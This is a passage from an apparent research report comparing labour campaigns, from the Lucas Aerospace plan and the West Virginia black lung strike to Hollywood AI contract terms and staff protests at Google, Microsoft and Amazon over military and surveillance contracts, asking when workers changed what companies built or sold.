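Management rejected the plan. The company wanted a smaller workforce and a bigger share of military markets, where profits were very high compared with other industries, according to *1976: The fight for useful work at Lucas Aerospace*. The stewards were asking it to keep more people and invest in products they had chosen for usefulness ahead of market value. Some of the ideas also suited the aerospace business poorly, and the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee (1976) itself acknowledged that other facilities might be better for making them. Accepting the plan would also have given the stewards a say over the whole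 product range, which few managers would willingly concede.

The stewards had allies in government. A group of them told a minister about the plan in December 1975, and Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, notes that ministers had discussed it with the workers' union representatives many times since. But the company never implemented the plan. MayDay Rooms judges that neither the government nor the unions could put enough pressure on management. Many of the workers later set up a centre for alternative technologies. Lucas effectively sacked Cooley in 1981.

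### Refusing work compared with proposing alternatives

The Lucas stewards gave their employer a detailed plan and got none of it, while the East Kilbride workers only refused to do certain work and kept that up for years. Managers can defeat a proposal by doing nothing, because it requires them to spend money, reorganise production and find customers. A refusal takes effect without their help, since the work stays undone until the company finds someone else to do it.

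The Lucas workers could not easily have backed their plan with a strike either. The company already wanted to cut its workforce by at least a fifth, so a threat to stop work would have had less force.

Proposals did better in Sydney, where the union backed them by refusing to work. At The Rocks, the ban kept the bulldozers away while residents worked out what they wanted instead. Another ban held up a large Lend Lease development until the company guaranteed in writing that it would include a new theatre to replace the old Theatre Royal. Developers accepted these terms because they needed the labourers to start work. The Lucas stewards had a more thorough plan, but the company's managers needed much less from them.

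Refusing work cannot make a company produce anything better, and the customer may go elsewhere. Chile had nowhere else to send its engines, but South Africa was much less vulnerable because other suppliers already provided four-fifths of its passbook photographs.

### What kept the campaigns going

Polaroid could fire Hunter with few consequences because few of her colleagues were openly involved. Fulton was harder to single out because he was a steward in a unionised factory whose workers had already condemned the Chilean regime. When he refused to work on the first engine, his colleagues quickly did the same. In Sydney, the union could protect its members in a similar way by stopping work at other sites, but only while they controlled their own branch. After Gallagher took over the branch, labourers could lose their jobs for staying loyal to the old leaders.

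Outside allies helped most when they could do something the workers could not. Sydney's residents made the bans more legitimate, because the union generally waited for residents to ask for a ban. Sympathetic governments later turned temporary bans into law. Supporters of the Polaroid boycott could keep up the pressure after the company had fired its organiser. Lucas's stewards had many meetings with ministers, but no minister made the company act.

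Support from other unions mattered just as much. In her doctoral thesis on the Sydney branch, now online as Burgmann (2022), Meredith Burgmann concludes that the bans could not last, especially without support from the other building unions. Whose fault that was has long been disputed. In *BLF NSW Defeat*, Taft, a leader of the Communist Party to which Mundey belonged, blamed the branch for isolating itself and complained that Mundey had dismissed the objection that the labourers' stoppages affected plumbers too. Armstrong mainly blames the other unions, but also quotes Mundey's later admission that the branch "took on too much". The crane drivers were an exception, striking for six weeks in support of the branch until Gallagher flew in replacements from Melbourne.

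The labourers seem to have remained committed to the bans. Thomas describes a mass meeting in late 1972, when building jobs were already hard to get, at which only about half a dozen people opposed a new ban. But the union had gained much of its strength during a long building boom, when labour was scarce, and its opponents moved against it as that advantage disappeared. The boom ended in 1974, the year of the takeover. Between 1973 and 1979, 57,000 Australian construction workers lost their jobs, or 30% of the national total.

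By then, some of its gains no longer depended on the union. In December 1972 it had banned the demolition of houses in Redfern, an inner suburb, after a developer evicted the Aboriginal people living there. Within about three months the federal government had bought the houses and handed the area to the Aboriginal community. Gallagher could not undo that sale by lifting the ban.

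## Have unions won a say over safety and new technology?

Several of the Sydney union's gains lasted because governments bought the sites or passed laws to protect them. Coal miners in West Virginia wanted a law from the start, and in February 1969 they stopped work to make the state compensate men with black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. Like most safety rules that unions have won, the law dealt with a danger to the union's own members. Unions have much less often won rules on what a company develops or whom it sells to, which is what AI developers' staff want when they object to a military contract or a hasty release.

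### The black lung strike

Starting in 1942, miners asked their union, the United Mine Workers of America, to take up black lung, but its leaders put them off until 1968, according to *Black Lung Movement*, an entry in West Virginia's online encyclopedia, e-WV. That November, an explosion at a mine in Farmington killed 78 men, and the union's president, Tony Boyle, defended the company on national television. Meanwhile, two doctors were touring the coalfields to teach miners about the disease. In December, a small group of miners founded the Black Lung Association, which hired a lawyer to oversee the drafting of a compensation bill.

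On 18 February 1969, 282 men walked out of a mine in Raleigh County against their union's wishes, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *February 18, 1969*. Monthly Review's *Rank-and-File Rebellions in the Coalfields, 1964-80* reports that fourteen nearby mines shut the next day, and that 12,000 men were out by the end of the week and 30,000 by the following Tuesday. When a committee of the legislature produced a weak bill, more miners stopped work. Two days later the lower house voted 94 to 1 for a version with changes the miners had demanded. By the time the state senate began its debate, 40,000 of West Virginia's 43,000 miners were on strike illegally, and the senate passed the stronger bill too.

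The order of events makes the strike's influence on the state law unusually clear, but its effect on the federal law that followed is harder to judge. Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act later that year. In *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*, the US mine safety agency (MSHA) calls the Farmington explosion a flashpoint for reform, so Congress might well have passed some kind of safety law without the strike. But e-WV says the events in West Virginia made black lung a national issue, and the Act limited dust in mines and compensated disabled miners and widows. It also gave miners the right to request a federal inspection, according to MSHA's *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act Passed*.

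In the early 1970s, about a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years had black lung. *A Scourge Returns* (Arnold, 2016) reports that the rate fell sharply under the new rules and then rose again. The most severe form of the disease affected 0.33% of these long-serving miners in 2000 and 3.23% in 2012. Terry Lilly, a former foreman, told Arnold that mine officials instructed him to alter dust measurements, and that his crew put the monitors under air vents when an inspector was coming. He said he had felt able to stop unsafe work when the unions were stronger.

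Weaker unions are only part of the explanation. Companies also now mine thinner seams, where the machines cut through rock that contains harmful silica. Black lung has persisted in Central Appalachia, where the strike took place. *Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners* (Myers, Blackley and colleagues, 2026) found it in 8.4% of the underground miners screened there between 1991 and 2024, compared with 1.5% in the rest of the country. The federal law outlasted the strike by decades, but it seems to have worked best while miners had enough power to insist that companies follow it.

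### The strike at Shell

In January 1973 the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers' union called more than 4,000 members out on strike at five Shell refineries and three chemical plants to win a say in how the company managed safety. *Our Lives Are at Stake* (Weisberg and Erlandson, 1973), an account from one of the union's local branches, lists five demands: a joint health and safety committee, pay for the workers who sat on it, the right to call in independent inspectors, access to company records on deaths and disease, and annual medical examinations at Shell's expense.

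Twelve other large oil companies had already agreed to joint committees. Shell refused, saying it was legally responsible for its employees' safety and could not share that responsibility. A spokesman called the committee an attempt at "featherbedding" (making employers pay for unnecessary work), because workers could then decide how long it was safe for them to work. An AI company could make a similar argument about releasing a model, since it would be liable for any harm and its staff would not.

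The union knew it could not beat Shell alone, so it appealed to environmentalists. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2016), the union argued that a company that didn't care about polluting its workers' bodies wouldn't care about polluting the environment. Eleven of the country's largest environmental organisations backed the strike and called for a boycott of Shell. The Sierra Club hesitated until March, and many of its members wrote angry letters saying the workplace was not an environmental issue.

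By April, Shell's US sales had fallen by 20 to 25%. This probably hurt Shell less than it appears to, because other oil companies were buying its petrol. Weisberg and Erlandson say that Shell's production was unaffected and that it lost no profits. The union was running out of money, even though strikers' picket pay was only $25 a week. A branch in Texas then defied the national leaders and negotiated its own settlement, and the strike ended in early June.

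The strikers got a health and safety clause, but it gave them little. A labour history podcast on Podbean describes its language as non-binding, and Weisberg and Erlandson call it "compromised". The Texas settlement did include the disease statistics the union had wanted. Shell also agreed to let the union review its pension fund.

The podcast quotes the historian Robert Gordon as saying that the union gained strong health and safety language at all the other oil companies for the first time. Twelve of those companies had signed their agreements before the Shell strike began, so the strike cannot have won those agreements. According to a 1973 report reprinted in The Militant, they came out of a wider campaign that winter, in which the union struck major oil firms across the country over health and wages. The Shell strike may have helped later, since nearly all of the union's subsequent contracts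 had stronger safety clauses.

The alliance with environmentalists continued through the 1970s and then weakened as factories closed. Companies threatened to shut plants or move them abroad if environmental laws passed, and many unions sided with their employers to protect their members' jobs.

### Pilots and the third seat

Jobs also complicated a campaign for a third person in the cockpit by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union. In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new airliner, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. ALPA objected and threatened a walkout. It called off the walkout after a deal that led to a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

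The task force, made up of a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an air force general, held ten days of public hearings. ALPA argued that two pilots could become overloaded, especially in crowded skies, and that a third person keeping watch would help to avoid collisions and could also help if a pilot fell ill. The manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had reduced the work, and that a bored third person could distract the other two.

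McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, sided with the airlines, concluding that the DC-9-80 was safe with a crew of two and that adding a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety". Jets with two-person crews had been flying in the United States since the mid-1960s and made 42% of scheduled airline departures in 1980, a year in which no scheduled US passenger flight had a fatal accident. Older accident statistics were less decisive. A Boeing study found that jets with two-person crews had the better record, but an analyst at Western Airlines found the opposite after classifying the causes of accidents differently.

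McLucas and colleagues rejected the suggestion that the pilots had invented a danger to protect jobs, calling it as mistaken as the claim that airlines cared only about profit. But the history of the dispute, set out in an appendix, made the pilots' safety claim harder to believe. In 1961 pilots and flight engineers fought over which group should occupy the third seat. In 1970 arbitrators gave United Airlines' pilots a three-person crew on the Boeing 737 for the length of one contract, and three other airlines followed. Pilots at one of those three, Frontier, accepted a contract without the third pilot in 1976. By 1979 only two US airlines still flew the 737 with three-person crews.

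When a union settles a safety demand in a pay contract, the demand looks negotiable. It was hard to argue that a third crew member was essential when most airlines flew the same aircraft without one. Some pilots' associations also supported crews of two, and the task force noticed that individual pilots tended to trust whichever arrangement they were used to.

ALPA had still kept a third person in some cockpits for about a decade, and it influenced the task force's other advice. McLucas and colleagues praised the union's safety record and recommended that ordinary airline pilots join the FAA teams that assessed new aircraft. They also supported faster work on collision-avoidance systems, which ALPA had pressed for.

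ALPA now campaigns to keep the second pilot. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* argues that airlines want smaller crews simply to cut costs. Its members' jobs are as much at stake as they were in 1981, but the evidence now supports them better. According to ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025), leaders of the European aviation regulator have publicly acknowledged that nobody has shown reduced crews to be as safe as two pilots. People are suspicious when workers make a safety claim that would also protect their jobs, but good evidence can still support the claim. AI staff who warn about a system that may also replace them should expect the same suspicion.

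### Norway's data agreements

The pilots were contesting a design that manufacturers had already finished. Norwegian metalworkers tried to get involved earlier in the design process. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, a co-inventor of object-oriented programming, worked on a research project for the Iron and Metal Workers' union, the country's largest. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Terje Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major research project carried out by a Norwegian union without employers.

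Earlier projects had been joint ventures with management. Running its own project let the union work out what its members wanted from computer systems before negotiating over them. Nygaard later said that several European unions had realized they needed their own understanding of the new technology.

Unions and employers then made "data agreements", contracts about introducing computer systems at work. The main national agreement, in a text from the labour movement archive Arbark (1978), mentions shop stewards whom workers elected under a general agreement on "systems based on data machines". In 1980 Nygaard told a seminar in New Zealand that agreements on new technology covered 90% of Norwegian workplaces, according to Papers Past's *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*. Their main provisions were the rights to be informed about new systems, to retrain and to take part in developing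 the systems.

This last right went further than what most unions have won, because it let workers try to change a system before it was finished. But it covered only the systems in their own workplace, not those a Norwegian computer manufacturer sold to other customers. To influence the computer industry itself, unions turned to politics. Elgsaas and Hegna's history of Norwegian computer policy describes how unions and political parties urged the government to support the country's young computer makers.

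The agreements' purpose also seems to have changed. *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* found that the laws and institutions of the 1970s, which were originally meant to promote democracy at work, had survived, but that unions and employers increasingly used them to raise productivity.

### What a German works council can stop

German works councils, which staff elect and which are legally separate from unions, have stronger powers over some kinds of technology. Germany's *Works Constitution Act* gives them co-determination over certain matters, which means the employer needs the council's agreement. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) warns employers that decisions they make on these matters without the council are invalid. This is close to a veto, but either side can take a deadlock to a conciliation committee with a neutral chair, and the committee's decision replaces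 the missing agreement.

For AI, the most important of these matters is monitoring. The Act covers technical equipment "designed" to monitor employees' conduct or performance, but the courts have extended this to any equipment capable of it. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, says 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. A works council can therefore delay many AI tools that employers did not buy for surveillance, because the tools record what people do.

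Co-determination also covers rules on how staff behave. Lawyers differ over what this means for chatbots. Orrick says that using ChatGPT falls outside this right because it affects only how people do their work. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers that set clear rules on how staff may use AI tools to agree those rules with the council. According to the National Law Review, the council also has a say if an employer uses AI in drawing up guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss.

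On other plans to bring AI into people's work, the employer has to inform the council and discuss the plan with it early enough for it to object, but can then go ahead. The European Union's AI Act also requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Covington notes that courts can enforce such duties and that authorities can fine employers who ignore the AI Act's requirement.

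Works councils also have a right to an expert. A council normally has to show that it needs outside advice before the employer must pay for it, but since a 2021 reform, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The National Law Review complains that this will be expensive, especially since the law doesn't define AI and councils may want a lawyer as well. The expert makes it harder for managers to win an argument just by knowing more about the system. Covington warns employers that this right can delay a project, which gives them a reason to involve the council early.

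*Artificial intelligence, work, power imbalance and democracy* (Klengel and Wenckebach, 2021) argues that such collective rights are essential when employers introduce AI. These rights would do less for staff who object to their own company's products. A works council at a German AI developer could probably block a tool that tracked how fast the company's engineers wrote code, but it would have no veto over the sale of that tool to a foreign police force. In companies with more than 100 employees, staff representatives have a right to be informed about production and investment plans and to discuss them, but management decides.

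### The Hollywood writers' AI terms

In the United States, which has no works councils like Germany's, Hollywood writers won their protections through a strike. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. According to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, the studios promised to tell writers when material they were given came from AI and not to force them to use AI. Under the same contract, text from an AI system does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot treat a chatbot as the first author and pay a writer less for rewriting its draft.

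These terms protect the pay and credit of writers a studio has hired, but they leave the studio free to experiment with AI and decide how many writers it needs. The 2023 contract also left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI models, though the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not.

The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, went a little further on AI training. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps all the 2023 protections and also requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that will generate material. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but it cannot block the deal. The two sides will also meet regularly to discuss how the studios use AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining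 Talks*.

The guild had more pressing concerns than AI this time. The studios had commissioned fewer projects since the strike, and the writers' health fund had lost $122 million from its reserves in two years. The guild secured an estimated $280 million in new company contributions to the fund, and members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). Concerns about AI had to compete with worries about medical bills. AI staff who bargain over a military contract may similarly have to choose between that issue and job security.

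Actors won a stronger restriction in 2026, on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that could take roles from human actors. Mondaq reports that a producer who wants to use one in a role that a human would otherwise play must bargain with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. Producers may do so only if the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or the actor's digital double, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The union argues that this test, which an arbitrator can enforce, will limit synthetic performers to a handful of cases. Producers may disagree about what counts as significant, and arbitrators will have to settle the question.

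Both contracts bind the studios, which are mostly customers of AI companies. If studios use fewer synthetic actors, AI developers may sell less video software to Hollywood, but they can still build it and sell it to everyone else. The writers' clause on training comes closest to affecting what developers build, because it concerns the scripts used to train models. During the 2026 talks, the studios declined to set a payment for licences to train on scripts. People with knowledge of the talks told TheWrap that no studio was about to sign such a licence (*Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*). Disney's recent partnership with OpenAI ended when OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator.

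## Did staff protests at Google, Microsoft and Amazon change their AI contracts?

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after thousands of its staff objected. They had no union and, unlike the Hollywood writers, no agreement that an arbitrator could enforce. Staff at Google, Microsoft and Amazon have since opposed several other contracts and products. The companies sometimes changed course afterwards, but the 2018 case is the only one in which staff were fairly clearly the main cause.

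### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google signed its contract in September 2017 as part of a push to sell cloud computing to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Many employees learned about the contract only in March 2018, when Gizmodo and The Intercept (2018) revealed it.

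In April about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to *In These Times*, they demanded that Google cancel Project Maven, its contract with the US military, and adopt a clear policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that a dozen resignations and a second petition followed. By June the letter had more than 4,600 signatures, and Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* counts at least 13 resignations. Executives had defended the contract, saying that the military used Google's tools for non-offensive tasks and that the tools would help save lives.

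On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. Accounts differ on what else she promised. The organisers told supporters that Google would not pursue similar Pentagon contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), but The Intercept's sources said the company had not ruled out other military AI work. A week later Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

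There is good evidence that staff caused Google's decision to leave Maven. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reports that Google was hoping to head off a rebellion. Google had no obvious commercial reason to leave, since a leaked internal email suggested that it expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Its competitors Amazon and Microsoft took over its work on drone footage, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Press coverage certainly helped, because most staff would not have known about Maven without it, but the coverage alone would probably not have persuaded Google to leave.

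Nine engineers in Google's cloud division also reportedly refused in 2018 to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's systems from other networks. Google needed the feature for sensitive government work, but managers postponed it. In October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) credits the AI principles for the withdrawal, but Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

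The Pentagon still got its system. Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, took on Maven, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

### Google's return to military work

Google gradually resumed working with the Pentagon. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the announcement, which gave global competition for AI leadership as a reason. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform for all its personnel that runs on Google's Gemini chatbot.

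The weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. By the strict test, staff changed Google's decision in 2018, the change probably would not have happened without them, and it lasted for years before changed conditions and a new policy reversed it.

Some effects of the protest outlasted the pledge. In March 2026 the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might back out again. Google had also just withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It told the government that it lacked the resources, but Tom's Hardware reports that internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Managers may have avoided the project, without a petition, partly because they remembered the last protest, but the records don't establish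 that.

### A search engine for China and face recognition for police

Later in 2018 Google staff protested against Dragonfly, a prototype search engine for China that would have hidden results the Chinese government censors. News of it leaked in August, and about 1,400 employees signed a letter that month asking for more information and a say in ethical decisions. Several hundred later called publicly for Google to cancel the project. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended it.

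Staff had more help this time. Vice President Mike Pence publicly told Google to stop Dragonfly, and members of Congress questioned Pichai about it. Google's privacy team also discovered that the Dragonfly engineers were using search data from a Chinese website the company owned, without the usual review. The engineers lost access to the data, which reportedly stalled their work. The privacy team, whose ordinary job was to check such things, probably did more to set the project back than the letters did. The petitioners made the project harder to revive, but Google might have dropped it without them.

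Amazon employees had less success with Rekognition, a face recognition service that the company sold to police. In June 2018 they asked Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, to stop those sales, and one of them later wrote that 450 people had signed the request. Amazon continued the sales until June 2020, when it suspended police use for a year. In 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely.

The timing suggests that the staff letter had little to do with Amazon's decision. Staff had been making their demand for two years without result. Amazon acted about two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, during protests across the country, and two days after IBM said it would leave the face recognition business. Civil liberties groups had also campaigned against Rekognition for years, and researchers had found that it made more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

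In 2019, more than 200 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million deal to supply the US Army with HoloLens headsets, which overlay digital images on what soldiers see. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. Microsoft handed the project to Anduril, a defence company, in 2025, but the staff protest played no visible part in this. The handover followed years of technical trouble and complaints from soldiers about headaches and nausea.

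### Project Nimbus and the 2024 dismissals

In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply Israel's government with cloud computing under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. That autumn about 400 of their employees, most of them at Amazon, signed an anonymous letter asking both companies to pull out.

The Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). With Maven, Google only had to let an 18-month contract expire. To meet the Nimbus protesters' demands, it would have had to break a contract written to keep it from withdrawing its services.

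Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Breese cites leaked training materials from 2022 showing that face detection and object tracking were available to Israeli ministries, including defence. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) adds that Nimbus also supplies Israel's main weapons makers.

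In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, staff held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 people, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*. Lovely puts the number at 50, which probably includes a second round of dismissals the following week. The workers disputed the legality of the firings.

Nimbus is still running, and protest inside the company has become riskier and less visible. When Sofia Liguori returned to DeepMind from maternity leave in 2025, a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels. She told Breese that the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language.

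### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military from some of its services in 2025. Employees had campaigned against its Israeli contracts since 2024 under the name No Azure for Apartheid, which refers to Microsoft's cloud service. In October 2024 the company fired one of the organisers, Hossam Nasr, the day after he held a vigil on its campus, he told In These Times. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

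On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with an Israeli-Palestinian publication and a Hebrew-language one, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days later. Protesters then camped on its campus and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several of them. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, and he thanked the Guardian for its reporting.

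More than a year of staff protest had led to reviews that cleared Microsoft, but the company withdrew the services seven weeks after the article appeared. The reporting therefore looks like the decisive cause. The journalists had found mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms already prohibited, so managers could act without conceding that the whole relationship was wrong. Smith's thanks for the reporting are weaker evidence, because Microsoft had just fired protesters and had a reason to credit someone else.

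Still, the Guardian relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. Some employees may have influenced the decision far more by talking to a reporter than others did by protesting in Smith's office. The protests also made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the story. I would call this a joint success, with most of the credit going to the press.

The change was also narrow. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

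### The Pentagon agreements of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a label previously applied only to foreign companies, as Nolan reports. Anthropic sued. A court in California found one version of the label unconstitutional, but a month later, in September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel version, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

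On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, staff at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged their companies to refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that "the other will give in", a phrase quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. The signatories thought this would stop working once everyone knew where the others stood. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI eventually signed, by Lovely's count.

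OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI signed its own agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Staff did not stop the sale, but they may deserve some credit for Altman's response, although the boycott was happening at the same time.

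Google took two months longer, and Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, used the time to run an unusually well-planned campaign. He reasoned that Google would not care much about losing 100 ordinary research engineers but would care about losing a few people who were very hard to replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic, which reportedly added to officials' doubts about relying on Google.

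Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body that would have to disclose when executives overruled it. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to assess the proposal. Junior colleagues looked at it, and Turner then heard nothing more. Managers kept telling him that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal.

On 27 April more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google cannot see what anyone does with its models on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet, so any limits it negotiates depend on trust.

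Google signed the deal the same day, The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". It says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote on social media that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Transformer also quotes a clause that gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

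Staff learned of the signing from news stories they shared in group chats. By 1 May, eight companies had agreements for AI on classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports.

Turner then left in June, and a Google director resigned over the military contracts the same month, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Dean left in August, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Liguori, resigned in October. Google replied that it has a consistent process for reviewing public contracts and safe channels for employees' concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

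The agreement is still in force, but Google gave way on one smaller matter in November, when an executive told UK staff that the company would not hold former employees to its lifetime ban on disparaging it. Breese credits Liguori, who had broken the ban in public, with helping to force the concession.

### The cases compared

| Case | Demand | Signatures | Company's response | State in late 2026 | Did staff change the decision? |
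|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Over 4,600 | Let the contract lapse and published AI principles | Other companies do the work; Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 | Yes, for almost seven years |
| Google, Dragonfly (2018) | More say, then cancellation | About 1,400 | Ended the project by July 2019 | No announced successor | Partly |
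| Amazon, Rekognition (2018) | Stop sales to police | About 450 | Refused, then suspended police use in 2020 | Amazon set no end date when it extended the suspension in 2021 | Probably not |
| Microsoft, HoloLens (2019) | Cancel the army contract | Over 200 | Refused | Anduril has run the project since 2025 | No |
| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus (from 2021) | Withdraw from the contract | About 400 in 2021 | Continued; Google fired 28 to 50 protesters | Still running | No |
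| Microsoft, Israeli surveillance unit (2025) | End all contracts with the Israeli military | Petition, vigils and sit-ins | Disabled some services for one unit | Other military contracts continued after the withdrawal | Partly, mainly through the press |
| Google, classified Pentagon work (2026) | Refuse all classified work | Over 600 | Signed the same day | In force | No |

### The companies' reasons for taking the work

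Executives have given reasons other than revenue for defence work. Bezos said in 2018 that the United States would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Lovely recounts that Hassabis told Time that people could no longer assume democratic values would win, and that there were serious threats. Google told staff in 2026 that it "proudly" works with the US military. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a statement in which Google also described itself as part of a "broad consortium" that supports national security.

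The Pentagon argues that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate in wartime. This argument has some force, because a government answers to voters and courts and Google's engineers do not. Few people would want a supplier to switch off a missile defence system because its staff disliked the president.

The protesters' best reply is that "lawful" permits more than most people realise. US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which Nolan's legal experts say amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Turner accepts, for the sake of argument, that democracies need military AI, but points out that Google could have supplied it only for agreed uses such as missile defence. The Pentagon would probably have rejected such terms, given how it treated Anthropic, but Google does not seem to have pushed very hard for them.

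### Why did Google give way in 2018 but not in 2026?

The Next Web emphasises money. Maven was worth a few million dollars to Google when the company gave it up, while the market for classified AI is worth tens of billions. But the 2026 agreement was worth only $200 million, according to a Reuters report cited in Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest*. That is about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue of roughly $400 billion. Google had also dropped a $10 billion bid in 2018. The price of the disputed contract therefore explains little about Google's decisions. Its other government business explains more, because by 2026 Google had a large share of military cloud work that a refusal might have put at risk, and it had much less to lose in 2018.

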